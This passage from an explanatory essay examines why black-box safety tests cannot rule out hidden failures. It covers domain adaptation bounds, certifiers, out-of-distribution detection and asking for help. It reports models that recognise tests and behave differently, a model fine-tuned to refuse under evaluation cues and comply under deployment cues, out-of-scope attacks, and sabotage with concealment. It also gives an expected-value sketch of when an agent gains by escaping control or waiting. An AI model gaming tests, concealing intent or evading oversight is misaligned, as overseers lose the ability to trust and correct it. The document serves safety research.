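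Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, applies similar reasoning to tests drawn at random. Consider two agents that behave alike except on certain trigger inputs, where one is safe and the other always fails. An input is a trigger with probability ε in testing and q in deployment. With probability (1 − ε)ⁿ, none of the n tests includes a trigger, and the results do not distinguish the agents. Srivastava proves that any estimate of the deployment failure rate has an average error of at least (q/4)(1 − ε)ⁿ for one of the two agents.

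Suppose again that corrupt backups are the trigger, with a probability of 1 in 10,000 in testing and 5% after the company changes its provider. With 2,000 tests, the average error is at least 0.01 when the two true rates are 0 and 0.05. The proof is valid, but its bound can be doubled to 0.02 by directly using the fact that the distances from any reported number to the two true rates add up to at least q, which is 0.05 here. The remedy is to include the trigger in the tests. By the rule of three, about 30,000 random tests would have a 95% chance of including at least one corrupt backup.

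The trigger can arise without a malicious designer. Srivastava gives two examples. One is a self-driving car whose test data contain little snow but whose owner lives where it snows all the time. The other is a language model that receives few toxic messages in testing but little else from some users.

### Assumptions about the deployment

The company can draw conclusions about deployment if it can limit how far deployment departs from testing. Let p be the average failure probability in testing. Suppose that most situations are at most W times as likely in deployment as in testing, and that the remaining ones have a total probability of m in deployment. The remainder includes everything the tests could not have contained. Then

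deployment failure rate ≤ W·p + m.

Failures in the first group are at most W times as likely in deployment as in testing, so they contribute at most W·p. In the remaining situations the agent might fail every time, which contributes at most m. With p = 10⁻⁴, W = 100 and m = 0.01, the bound is 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02. Showing that p is that low takes about 30,000 tests without failure. The company's 2,000 clean tests support only p ≤ 0.0015, which gives a bound of 0.16. More tests of the same kind can shrink the first term, but the bound would still be 0.01 even if the agent never failed on the test distribution.

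No formula can give a tighter bound without further assumptions, because some agents fail at exactly the rate this one gives. For example, the change of backup provider made corrupt backups 500 times as common. With p = 10⁻⁴ and m = 0, the formula gives 0.05, which is exactly that agent's new failure rate.

The assumption that W is small can fail even when every feature of a situation shifts only slightly. Suppose that a situation has 1,000 independent features, each with a bell-shaped distribution, and that every feature's average shifts by a tenth of a standard deviation between testing and deployment. Each shift alone would be easy to miss. But the ratios for the separate features multiply, so about 55% of deployment situations have a ratio above 100. If the company sets W to 100, m is about 0.55 and the bound is useless. The ratio between two such distributions also has no finite maximum.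 *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026) develops estimates for this case.

The theory of domain adaptation, which studies how to train a classifier on one distribution and use it on another, requires less. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, compare the two distributions only in respects that matter to the rules the learner could have chosen. In its basic form, their bound is

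deployment error ≤ test error + D + λ.

D is the largest difference, over all pairs of rules in the class, between how often the two rules disagree in testing and how often they disagree in deployment. λ is the sum of the best rule's errors in testing and deployment, where the best rule is the one in the class that makes this sum smallest. The derivation compares the chosen rule with the best rule. The chosen rule's error rate in deployment is at most the best rule's error rate there plus the rate at which the two disagree there. That rate of disagreement exceeds their rate in testing by at most D, and in testing they disagree only where at least one of them errs.

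For the file agent, this theorem would apply to single decisions, such as whether a backup is complete, and not to a three-year sequence of commands. The company could estimate D without running the agent, from snapshots of the folders it is about to inherit. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (2019) notes that finite samples without correct answers are enough to estimate D if the class of rules is not too rich. As the class includes more rules, D grows towards the total variation distance. To find λ, however, the company has to know the right answers in deployment, and if λ is large, there is no hope of successful adaptation.

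Both terms reflect real obstacles to learning, not just the method of proof. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben David, Lu and colleagues, 2010) examined which assumptions about the two distributions a learner needs. According to *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020), even when λ is small and the right answer for each input stays the same, a learner can have an error above one half, with a probability above one half, if the distributions of inputs are too far apart. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives a version of the indistinguishability argument in this field, describing two problems that look identical in the training data but require different predictions on inputs that occur only in deployment. Making the training and deployment inputs look alike to the classifier does not supply the right answers for those deployment inputs.

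Even under favourable assumptions, a learner can need more examples than it can collect. Ben-David and Urner, in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, found that the number needed grows without limit as the set of possible inputs gets larger, although most of the examples can come without answers, which often makes them much cheaper to collect.

### Assumptions about behaviour between tests

A different approach is to limit how abruptly the agent's behaviour can change between situations. Suppose that each situation is a point in a cube with sides of length 1, and that a safety score, negative when the agent does harm, changes by at most K per unit of distance. If a test gives a score of g, every situation within a distance of g/K is also safe. The tester needs to know the score itself, because a pass shows only that the score was not negative. The score could be zero, so a pass alone does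 not guarantee that any other situation is safe.

The difficulty is the number of tests required. Let g/K be 0.05, and measure distance by the largest difference in any one feature. Each test then covers a cube with sides of 0.1. Two features require 10² = 100 tests, but 100 features require 10¹⁰⁰, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. If real situations vary in only a few independent ways, fewer tests are needed, about 100,000 for five dimensions, but the testers would have to show that no situation lies far from the ones they covered. Smoothness is also a doubtful assumption for a system that reads text. Changing "complete" to "incomplete" in a backup log should change what the file agent does, so K cannot be small.

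Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying Plans under Model Mismatch*, work out what smoothness can achieve for robots. Engineers have a simulator and a limited number of measurements from the real machine, each showing how one control input changed its state. Before running a fixed sequence of inputs, they want to know whether it will avoid an obstacle. The unknown is how the machine differs from the simulator. A certifier either returns a tube, which gives a set of possible states for each step, or issues no certificate.

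Suppose the plan passes through a gap in the measured states. Given any smooth model of the machine that fits the data, adding a bump of height a to its dynamics inside the gap gives one possible machine, and subtracting the same bump gives another. Both fit every measurement, but their states differ by 2a after the plan crosses the gap, so any tube that contains both must have a half-width of at least a. The data do not limit a, so no finite width is enough. Huang and colleagues state this as a trilemma. A certifier cannot at once cover every machine that fits the data, keep the tube finite, and leave the simulator's error unrestricted away from the measurements. The proof is correct if the plan enters such a gap.

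If smoothness is limited, a difference of a given size can go undetected only in a gap between tests that has some minimum width. If the limit is on curvature, a gap of radius h can hide a difference roughly proportional to h², so halving the gap cuts the hidden difference to about a quarter. Later steps of the plan may then magnify the remaining difference.

ForeReach, the certifier that Huang and colleagues propose, requires the user to supply a bound on how fast the simulator's error can change. Two measurements can refute the bound by differing more than it allows, but no number of measurements can establish it. Huang and colleagues tested ForeReach on two simulated machines, against methods that include global calibration, which fits a single error bound to all the measurements. On a simple moving mass, global calibration certified every plan that left the measured region. Half of those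 plans were unsafe, and none of the tubes computed to enclose the mass's path contained the true path. ForeReach certified none of those plans, and it certified 99.8% of the safe plans in the measured region.

For a simplified car, global calibration did worse with 400 measurements than with 25. For plans outside the measured region, the share of true paths inside its tubes fell from 42% to 4.5%. The extra measurements all came from the region already measured, so they narrowed the error bound everywhere without providing information about what happens outside that region.

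In 45,000 further evaluations, the plans came from a learned policy. ForeReach did not certify 5.1% of the quarter closest to the measurements and 95.9% of the quarter farthest away, and the rank correlation between distance and non-certification was 0.697. This is mostly a check that the method works as designed, since its tubes are built to widen with distance. The evaluations also reuse the same plans with different amounts of data, so they are not 45,000 independent trials. The practical finding is that measurements are more useful along the routes the policy takes. When Huang and colleagues placed 400 measurements there, ForeReach certified 97.1% of the safe plans, compared with 69.5% for 400 on a fixed grid.

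They also gave ForeReach a false bound on how fast the simulator's error could change. The error changed up to 31.7 times as fast as the bound allowed, but no pair of measurements contradicted the bound, and ForeReach certified a plan that hit the obstacle. Even after they halved the bound, the measurements contradicted it in only 9 of 140 conditions.

### Are real systems like the altered agent?

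Agent B was built to fail on exactly the inputs that nobody tested. Nobody builds ordinary agents that way, and most new inputs resemble earlier ones. For example, no two Waymo trips are identical, yet its cars have kept a good injury record on pre-mapped urban roads. The indistinguishability argument alone gives no reason to expect that record.

A lemma in Srivastava's paper supports the reply. Suppose each situation has the same probability ε of being a trigger. Then the expected share of triggers is ε in both testing and deployment, whatever the two distributions are. So if where an agent fails is unrelated to how deployment differs from testing, its failure rate in testing is, on average, a fair guide to its failure rate in deployment. Under this construction, Srivastava's minimum error for a tester who may choose any inputs is correspondingly small, about 0.00002 for 2,000 tests and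 ε = 0.0001.

The failure rate can be much higher in deployment than in testing even without privileged information, such as a secret key to the triggers. Srivastava's conclusion that such information is required is too strong. The location of the failures and the change in the inputs can have a common cause, as they do for the car in the snow. The testers saw little snow, so they had little chance to find and correct the mistakes that the car makes there, and the owner then drives only in snow.

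In Huang and colleagues' experiments with a simplified car, the simulator's error is exactly zero until the tyres approach the limit of their grip. Measurements from gentle driving therefore match the simulator perfectly and cannot reveal the error that appears near that limit. In a related test, the error was flat at every measured point but rose above a certain speed, and three methods that estimate its steepness from data all returned zero.

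Extrapolation works much better when the behaviour is simple. If the simulator's error is known to be linear and the measurements vary in enough directions, a finite number of them is enough to bound the error everywhere. Huang and colleagues compared a linear machine with one whose error has such a bend. The range of false bounds that passed the consistency check but still gave wrong tubes was about nine times as wide for the machine with the bend. Large language models are not linear, and their developers have no independent source for a bound like the one ForeReach needs.

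Two collections of tests cited by Srivastava, BackdoorLLM and ELBA-Bench, also give direct evidence that agents like B can exist. They document language models that behave normally until a particular instruction or hidden pattern appears. Somebody planted those triggers, so the collections do not show how often ordinary training produces one. Even a trigger that is neither rare nor hidden can escape testing if the agent can tell a test server from a live one, because being on a live server can itself be the trigger.

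## What if the system can tell that it is being tested?

Even if the company fills its test server with every kind of folder that the live servers hold, including corrupt backups, the test server still differs from a live one, perhaps because all its files have the same date and no staff ever log in. If the agent's commands depend on such signs, the tests measure only what it does when the signs are present. More tests of the same kind add little, because the same signs are present in each one. Most other gaps in a test set are easier to close, because testers can add a missing case, such as a new backup format, once they think of it.

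A system shows *evaluation awareness* when its behaviour depends on signs that it is being tested. This does not require an intention to deceive, since an agent may just have learned to rely on tidy file dates. Santos-Grueiro points out that such an agent's test results can look the same as those of an agent that pursues a different objective when it is not being tested.

### The non-identifiability theorem

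Santos-Grueiro calls a finite test procedure an *evaluation regime*, E. It fixes a finite set of histories that the testers can observe. The *awareness signal* Z(E) is any information available to the agent that correlates with the regime, however weakly. The *indistinguishability set* of an agent contains every hypothesis about its alignment that would give all possible test results the same probabilities. When different hypotheses fall into one set, they are *normatively indistinguishable*. The theorem makes three assumptions:

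1. The testers observe behaviour only on the finite set of histories.
2. Some of the possible policies depend on the awareness signal.
3. Two of the possible policies coincide on the observed histories and diverge elsewhere.

It concludes that no test using this regime can determine which of the two policies the agent has. The proof again uses the indistinguishability argument, and even repeating the tests without limit would not show which policy the agent has.

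The proof is correct, but it never uses the assumption about the awareness signal, and the assumption about the two policies already contains most of the conclusion. The theorem is also about identifying which policy the system follows. Judging safety doesn't always require that, since both policies might be safe.

The theorem can be adapted to evaluation awareness by choosing a safe policy and an unsafe one that agree on every history when the signal indicates a test, but disagree on the same histories when it indicates real use. By the same proof, the testers could cover every history that will occur on the live servers and still learn nothing about which policy they have. Formally, the live signal is one more untested input, but the testers can include it only by making the test look like real use.

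Santos-Grueiro also bounds how much an agent's behaviour can differ between testing and deployment. Let I be the mutual information between the signal Z and the setting, when testing and deployment are equally likely. The total variation distance between the agent's actions in the two settings is then at most √(2I), because the setting can influence the actions only through Z. For I = 0.005, the bound is 0.1. The total variation distance between the signals in the two settings gives a more direct bound. If no procedure could correctly tell testing from deployment more than 55% of the time, the probability of any action could differ by at most 0.1. Both bounds require Z to include everything the agent observes, including the task itself.

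### Two constructed examples

Santos-Grueiro illustrates the theorem with simulated agents that cross a ten-by-ten grid containing lava. In the test layouts, blue guardrails always surround the bridge, while in deployment they are present half the time. A robust agent avoids the lava either way. A conditional agent takes the safe path when it detects enough guardrails and a risky shortcut when it doesn't. Each agent ran 100,000 test episodes, and the robust agent failed in 0.009% of them and the conditional agent in 0.008%. In deployment, the robust agent failed in 0.024% of episodes and the conditional agent in 48.4%, so the conditional agent must have failed in about 97% of the layouts without guardrails. The testers could have exposed it by removing the guardrails from some test layouts, but only if they had known that the guardrails mattered.

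The other example is a real language model, Llama-3.2-3B, which Santos-Grueiro fine-tuned on about 1,500 examples. Each request came with a preamble indicating either evaluation or deployment. The model learned to output a "refuse" label after the evaluation preamble and a "comply" label after the deployment preamble. On new requests with the same preambles, it chose the right label every time.

Reworded preambles gave much worse results. Of 1,440 that indicated an evaluation, 458 produced the "refuse" label and the rest produced no valid label. Of 1,440 that indicated deployment, one produced "comply" and 501 produced "refuse". Santos-Grueiro pools the two groups into a success rate of 15.9% and concludes that the model's policy differed from the one in the explicit test about 84% of the time. That overstates the change, because most of the failures produced no valid label. The success rate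 for the evaluation preambles alone was 31.8%, and none of them produced "comply".

The example proves that a few hundred steps of ordinary fine-tuning can give a language model a policy of this kind. It does not show that training produces such policies when nobody intends it, because here the training data taught the switch directly. For the same reason, it cannot support Santos-Grueiro's claim that a preference for simple rules during training fails to exclude such policies in practice. The results with reworded preambles suggest that the model learned particular phrases rather than a general concept of a test.

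### How often models recognise a test

Most published figures for models trained in the ordinary way measure whether a model recognises that it is being tested. A model that recognises a test may still act as it would anywhere else, so these figures show only that evaluation awareness is possible.

Researchers often search a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers, for remarks about being tested. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems for deception, reported that the rate of such remarks rose from 2% to 20.6% during an experimental OpenAI training run. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives Apollo's results for a much newer model. Awareness of a test appeared in Astra's reasoning in 41.1% of samples at a very high reasoning setting and 50.6% at its maximum setting. The rate for GPT-5.5 at the same very high setting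 was 27.7%.

Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of one Apollo test, compared with 36 of 100 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. If the runs were a random sample of real use, 10,000 would determine the rate quite precisely. But Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way, given Astra's high awareness of being tested and the three days Apollo had for testing.

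A model can also recognise a test without writing that it has. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) therefore asked 12 models directly, using up to five questions per transcript, to classify 413 transcripts of tests and 333 of real use. The probability that a random test transcript got a higher score than a random real one was between 0.76 and 0.89, depending on the model, where guessing would give 0.5. The newest closed model from each developer did better than its predecessors. Constantin (2026), in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*, reports that Neo Research also found this ability in Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

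A score of 0.89 implies that, at some threshold, the model flags tests at least 53 percentage points more often than real use. A policy that acted on those flags could have failure rates that far apart in tests and in real use. But the models in this experiment classified finished transcripts, whereas a model in use has seen only part of one. The test transcripts also contained more short questions and the real ones more coding sessions, so the models may have succeeded partly by recognising the type of task. Li and colleagues treat their figures as an upper limit on how well the models recognise tests unprompted, assuming that the models answer honestly.

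Anthropic also looks for awareness of testing in a model's internal activity. An investigator with tools for reading that activity reviews each transcript from an automated audit, and a judge scores the evidence from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the readings connect awareness of a test to a concrete choice. Claude Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models, according to the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026). cheema objects that Anthropic gives little indication of how the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or by how much. The objection is fair, because without that information nobody can correct the test results for the effect of awareness.

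### How recognition changes behaviour

Correcting test results for a system's awareness of the test would not always make the system look less safe. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes a study by Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen, who tested whether six models respect warnings and compared the results with similar situations in records from Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. The models' reasoning mentioned a test in 57.0% to 83.7% of the test attempts and in 4.6% to 23.5% of the real ones.

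The models' success seems to have depended more on what they thought the test was for than on whether they recognised it as a test. They succeeded in 61.3% of attempts when they inferred the correct purpose, but in only 22.8% when they mistook it for a test of resistance to malicious instructions. The comparison doesn't prove that the wrong guess caused the failures, and the researchers acknowledge that they could match test cases to real ones only approximately.

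An experiment gives better evidence about causes if it changes only the cue that the system is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) took a task that offered a tempting shortcut and added one sentence saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. This cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls this work tentative, and it covers a single environment.

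A model may also mistake real use for a test. The UK AI Security Institute gave Astra simulated cybersecurity tasks in which internet access appeared to be on by accident. According to OpenAI, Astra attacked targets outside its scope in 60 of 499 runs, and did so in 2 of 500 runs when the instructions more explicitly ruled out internet access. Astra often considered in its reasoning that it might be in a simulation, so the Institute could not tell whether it would have attacked real targets. In earlier security incidents, however, other developers' models wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before acting outside their scope.

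### The dangerous-or-uninformative argument

Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, argue that safety tests of a sufficiently capable long-term planner are likely to be either dangerous or uninformative. Their argument has three main premises:

- The agent plans over a long period to maximise its reward.
- People can withhold the reward, so the agent would gain by taking that power away from them.
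- The agent is capable enough to do this if it gets the chance, and to recognise a chance that isn't real.

If a test gives the agent a real chance to escape control, the test itself may cause the disaster. If the chance is fake, the agent recognises this and behaves as a safe agent would, so the testers learn nothing. Cohen and colleagues conclude that governments should not let developers build sufficiently capable agents of this kind.

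A fake opportunity can be less convincing when the agent has more to gain from it and less to lose. Let q be the agent's probability that the opportunity is real, G its gain from success, and L its loss if the testers catch it. Trying is worthwhile when qG > (1 − q)L, or q > L/(G + L). If G is nine times L, the threshold is 0.1, so an agent that puts the probability at only 0.3 will try, and a fairly crude fake exposes it. But a long-term planner can also wait. If it expects a later opportunity with q = 0.9 and would lose little by the delay, waiting is worth about four times as much as trying now, which makes a patient unsafe agent harder to test.

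The argument assumes that the system can recognise fakes, which is not yet reliably true. The Institute's simulation revealed unwanted behaviour without touching any real system, although the doubt about simulated targets weakens this evidence. It is also unclear whether current language models pursue reward over long periods. Many of their known faults look more like carelessness, which an agent has no reason to hide. Developers can also test earlier, weaker versions, but they must assume that the stronger version has the same tendencies. These objections limit how far the argument applies to present systems more than they refute it for the agents it describes.

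### What other evidence can add

Realistic tests give a system less information for telling whether it is being tested. OpenAI took 54,218 past tasks from its employees' use of Codex, removed the last turn of each conversation, and had Astra generate a new one while another model simulated the tools. A judge model compared each result with the original and mistook the simulation for the real one 42.6% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour and GPT-5.6 Sol received 73. When OpenAI excluded tasks where either model's reasoning showed awareness of being tested, Astra still had about 57% fewer flags than Sol.

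These tests provide evidence about situations that arose in real use and contain fewer signs that they are tests, but some signs remain. Astra's reasoning showed test awareness in 9.6% of the simulated tasks, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic, which came from several models. A judge's mistakes can't establish the limit on behaviour derived above, because that limit depends on what any procedure could detect. According to Infobae, OpenAI warns that an environment that seems realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next.

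Examining internal states can distinguish two agents that act alike in every test. Santos-Grueiro includes these states in the observed history, which makes two policies distinguishable if their internal states differ. Someone must still work out which states indicate an unsafe policy, because two safe networks can also differ internally.

Researchers with access to a model's internals can also suppress its representation of being in a test without changing the test. Anthropic tried this on Claude Opus 4.6, in an experiment that the blogger thezvi quotes in *Claude Opus 4.6*. The model became modestly more willing to cooperate with misuse and harmful system prompts, while other evaluations changed little. Anthropic suggests that the model may behave worse in real use than in tests, or that suspicion of a test may be part of how it recognises misuse, in which case it would have the same suspicion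 in real use.

A model's chain of thought can reveal a plan before the model acts on it. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) explain in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that models of the usual design need the chain of thought as working memory when their reasoning is long enough. They warn that harmless-looking text is not strong evidence of safety, because on easier tasks a model may do the harmful part of its reasoning without writing it down. Models are also gaining control over what they write. When OpenAI imposed artificial rules on the reasoning, such as alternating capital and small letters, Astra followed them in 60.9% of medium-length chains, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

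Monitoring in deployment observes the behaviour that tests only try to predict, so it works even if the model recognises every test. OpenAI monitors all external use of Astra that involves tools. Full coverage is important because, if only some use were monitored, an agent could respond to signs of a monitor as it does to signs of a test. Fadelli's *AI models can answer differently when told they are being watched* reports an experiment in which ten older models were given cues that their answers might be monitored or that they would not be. Compliance with a rule differed by about 5 to 50 percentage points between the two conditions.

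A monitor also has to recognise misbehaviour when it occurs. OpenAI instructed Astra to sabotage its software and conceal the sabotage. A sensitive monitor with access to the full record, including Astra's actions, caught almost all of it, but the production system sometimes gave a case too low a priority to alert the security team. Even a perfect monitor would be too late to prevent the file agent's worst mistake if it reported a deletion only after the last copy was gone.

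## Which measures help with unfamiliar inputs, and what do they assume?

To prevent a bad deletion, the company needs a measure that works before the agent acts. Most such measures use *abstention*, in which the agent declines to act in an unfamiliar situation, usually by asking someone for help or taking a safe default action such as keeping the file. The measures differ in how they identify unfamiliar situations, but they always depend on an assumption that the test results cannot confirm.

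### Stating an operating domain

An *operating domain* is a written list of the conditions in which a system may work. The company could confine its agent to folders backed up by the old provider. In the earlier bound on the deployment failure rate, W·p + m, an operating domain reduces m, the probability of situations that the tests hardly covered or missed. If the agent abstains in all of those situations except a fraction r that nobody recognises, then

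deployment failure rate ≤ W·p + r·m.

With the earlier values (p = 10⁻⁴, W = 100 and m = 0.01), recognising 90% of the departures lowers the bound from 0.02 to 0.011. Recognising the rest would lower it by only another 0.001, because the remaining 0.01 is the first term, which concerns situations inside the domain.

A short conventional program can reliably enforce some conditions, for example by reading the provider's name in each backup. It will miss a change that no field records, such as a software update after which the old provider's backups are sometimes corrupt. The company can estimate r for the departures it has thought of by staging them, but it can't do this for the others. Waymo's restriction to pre-mapped roads is comparatively easy to enforce, since a car can check its position against a map. But restricting where a system operates doesn't prevent failures inside that domain,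 and the school buses that Waymo's cars passed in Austin were on pre-mapped roads.

### When can a detector learn what is unfamiliar?

Engineers use out-of-distribution detectors for departures that nobody can list. A detector gives each input a score and raises an alarm when the score crosses a threshold. One common score is the highest probability the model assigns to any answer, since a low maximum suggests the model is uncertain. Other detectors measure the input's distance from the training data or how much the outputs of several separately trained models differ.

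Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, framed the detection of unfamiliar inputs as a problem in learning theory. The detector trains only on familiar inputs, then has to sort a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar ones. Detection is learnable if, as the number of familiar examples grows, the detector's error rate approaches the best achievable rate for every pair of familiar and unfamiliar distributions under consideration.

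That is impossible when the two kinds of input may overlap. Suppose that half of the situations in use are unfamiliar and that 20% of the familiar ones come with a certain short log. In one world, every unfamiliar situation also comes with that log, so the best rule rejects it and is wrong 10% of the time. In another world, unfamiliar situations have logs that never occur in familiar ones, so the best rule accepts the short log and is never wrong. The training data are the same in both worlds, so more of them cannot help to distinguish the two. A detector that accepts the short log is wrong 50% of the time in the first world, and one that rejects it is wrong 10% of the time in the second.

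Ruling out overlap is not enough either, because an input that has not appeared yet may be unfamiliar or just rare. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, prove that detection can remain impossible even when there is no limit on how many examples the learner may take before stopping. Their positive results need further assumptions. The simplest result assumes that every unfamiliar input is more than a distance τ from every familiar one. The detector then accepts whatever lies within τ of a training example and rejects everything else. It never accepts an unfamiliar input, and it rejects familiar inputs less often as the examples cover more of the familiar region.

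The number of examples needed depends on the dimension. If the familiar region is divided into N cells, each small enough that any two points in it are within τ of each other, then after n examples the expected share of familiar inputs in cells without an example is at most N/(en), where e is about 2.718. For the 100,000 cells of the earlier five-dimensional cube, keeping the expected false alarm rate below 1% takes at most 3.7 million examples. These examples take fairly little work, because nobody has to run the agent on them or judge the result. But with 100 dimensions, the number needed is again impractically large.

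In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), the extended version of their paper, Fang and colleagues study detectors built from fully connected neural networks. They show that when familiar and unfamiliar inputs do not overlap, detection is learnable for these detectors if and only if the set of possible inputs is finite. Digital inputs of limited length always meet that condition. But a detector can meet the definition of learnability by memorising every familiar input, so the result does not make detection practical. Fang and colleagues conclude that nobody should expect one detection algorithm to work everywhere.

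The gap assumption fails for the file agent's worst case, because a corrupt backup that looks complete is close to a complete one in everything the detector can measure. The detector also tests only whether an input resembles the training data, and an agent can fail on inputs that resemble it.

According to *AP-OOD* (2026), many existing detectors assume a classifier with a fixed list of answers, which a language model lacks because it generates text. The paper's method uses the representations of individual tokens and improves detection in summarisation and translation, which are much narrower tasks than running a company's servers.

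### Asking for help

A detector is useful only if the agent then does something sensible. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, study an agent that starts with no knowledge and may make mistakes it can never repair. Alone, it faces a hopeless choice. One untried action may lead to high reward forever and another to disaster, and trying them is the only way to find out. They therefore add a mentor, who on request shows the agent what to do. At each step:

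1. An ordinary learning algorithm proposes an action, such as deleting a file.
2. The agent searches its stored situations for the most similar one in which the mentor took that action.
3. If that situation is more than a distance ε away, or there is none, the agent asks the mentor, copies the answer and stores it.
4. Otherwise it takes the proposed action. It also asks at random times, to train the algorithm in step 1.

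The guarantee assumes what Plaut and colleagues call *local generalization*. If the agent takes an action the mentor chose in one situation and uses it in another, its chance of avoiding catastrophe differs from the chance under the mentor's own choice there by at most L times the distance between the two situations. An unaided mistake can happen only in step 4, so it adds at most Lε to the chance of catastrophe. If the learning algorithm makes R mistakes on average, the total added is at most LεR. The agent uses a smaller ε for longer planned deployments, so this total shrinks towards zero as the planned length grows.

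The share of steps on which the agent asks also falls. When the agent asks in step 3, its proposed action is wrong at most R times on average. If the action is right, the newly stored situation is more than ε from every earlier stored situation with the same action. Only a limited number of such points fit into a bounded region, roughly (1/ε)ⁿ for each action if a situation has n dimensions. Once they cover the region, nearly all new situations are close to a stored one.

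*Regret* is the mentor's expected total reward minus the agent's when both start from the same state. Leaving the mentor's path can lose at most the reward from all T steps, so regret is at most about T times the added chance of catastrophe. Both regret and requests grow roughly as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), apart from logarithmic factors in the regret. Per step, both therefore approach zero as T grows, but extremely slowly when the number of dimensions, n, is large. Ignoring constants, the bound on requests over the file agent's 547,500 commands is 3.7% of steps for one dimension, 33% for five and 94% for 100. In five dimensions, halving that share requires a deployment 4,096 times as long.

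The safety bound is even weaker at this scale. With five dimensions and every constant set to 1, the bound on the added probability of catastrophe stays above 1 until about 10²⁰ steps, so it doesn't limit the added risk over the company's three years. The theorem shows that an agent can in principle learn safely and become self-sufficient, but Plaut and colleagues say their algorithm is not ready for practical use. They expect the bounds to improve considerably if the agent starts with existing data, which it lacks in their model.

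Local generalization is also hard to ensure. It requires two backup logs to count as far apart even if the only difference is that one says "complete" and the other "incomplete". Plaut and colleagues reply that a suitable encoding would separate them, and that the agent needs only the distances, not the encoding itself or the value of L. But the distances must be exact, a requirement they compare to having a perfect out-of-distribution detector, and whoever supplies the distances must already know which differences matter. Regret, in the mathematical sense, is also measured against the mentor, so the agent can lose the file without any regret if the mentor would trust the same corrupt backup.

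### What happens when agents try it

In *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, Plaut describes experiments on asking for help in CoinRun, a video game. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level, and the agent collected it about 95% of the time. When the experimenters moved the coin elsewhere, the agent skilfully ran past it to the right-hand wall. They then let the agent hand over to a mentor for the rest of a level, and compared ways of deciding when it should do so.

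Two established detectors, an ensemble and one that draws a boundary around the training data, did no better than asking for help at random. Plaut suggests that a small coin in a new place is a subtler change than most detectors are built for. A threshold on the highest action probability did better, as did a rule that asks with a fixed probability at every step. The second rule works because an agent that has not finished after a long time has probably gone wrong. It would be little use to the file agent, which can do damage with its first command.

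Language models may have better signals of their own uncertainty. Plaut and collaborators gave 15 models multiple-choice questions from five datasets. In models tuned for chat, the probability of the chosen answer was a poor estimate of the chance that it was right, but it was higher for right answers than for wrong ones. This difference was clearer in more capable models. A threshold on this probability could therefore help identify wrong answers even when the probabilities are inaccurate, but setting it would require cases with known answers.

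Another experiment used ToolEmu, a set of 144 tasks in which a language model operates tools. One prompt told 12 models to quit whenever they could not rule out bad consequences or needed more information to act safely. On scales from 0 to 3, the average safety score rose by 0.40 and the average helpfulness score fell by 0.03. A prompt that only mentioned the option to quit raised safety by 0.17. These results are encouraging for a measure that only changes the prompt, although another language model did the scoring. The experiment also had no comparison prompt that urged safety without mentioning quitting, so quitting itself may not explain the gain.

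Asking for help also requires an agent that reports its uncertainty honestly. Plaut accepts that a misaligned agent would probably avoid asking, and proposes the method as part of training rather than as a way to catch such agents. When no mentor is available, an agent can fall back on a safe default. Plaut describes a theorem by Liaw and Plaut for an agent that explores outwards from familiar situations and abstains in very unfamiliar ones. The agent's average shortfall against the best policy goes to zero if situations are drawn independently from a fixed distribution and rewards change gradually with distance.

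### Acting on the worst plausible theory

The methods so far measure how unusual a situation looks. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) instead considers what could happen under every theory of the world that the evidence leaves plausible. A guardrail, a program that checks each proposed action, starts with a prior probability for each theory and updates it as data arrive. It ranks the theories from most to least probable. A theory counts as plausible if its probability is at least α times the combined probability of itself and all the theories ranked above it. The guardrail blocks an action if the probability of harm is too high under any plausible theory.

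If α is less than δP, where P is the prior probability of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the true probability of harm is at most the highest probability of harm under any plausible theory, at every time and for every action considered. The data need not be independent.

The proof uses the inverse of the true theory's current probability. If the true theory generates the data, the expected value of this inverse never rises from one observation to the next. A non-negative quantity with that property has at most a δ chance of ever reaching 1/δ times its starting value. So with probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory's probability always stays above δP, and hence above α, and the theory remains in the plausible set. The highest harm estimate in the set is therefore at least as high as the true theory's.

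Suppose the company has two theories about its new backup provider. A backup marked complete is corrupt with probability 0.001 under the *sound* theory and 0.05 under the *faulty* theory. The company gives the theories prior probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 respectively and wants δ = 0.05, so α must be below 0.005. It sets α to 0.004 and blocks any deletion whose probability of harm may exceed 0.01.

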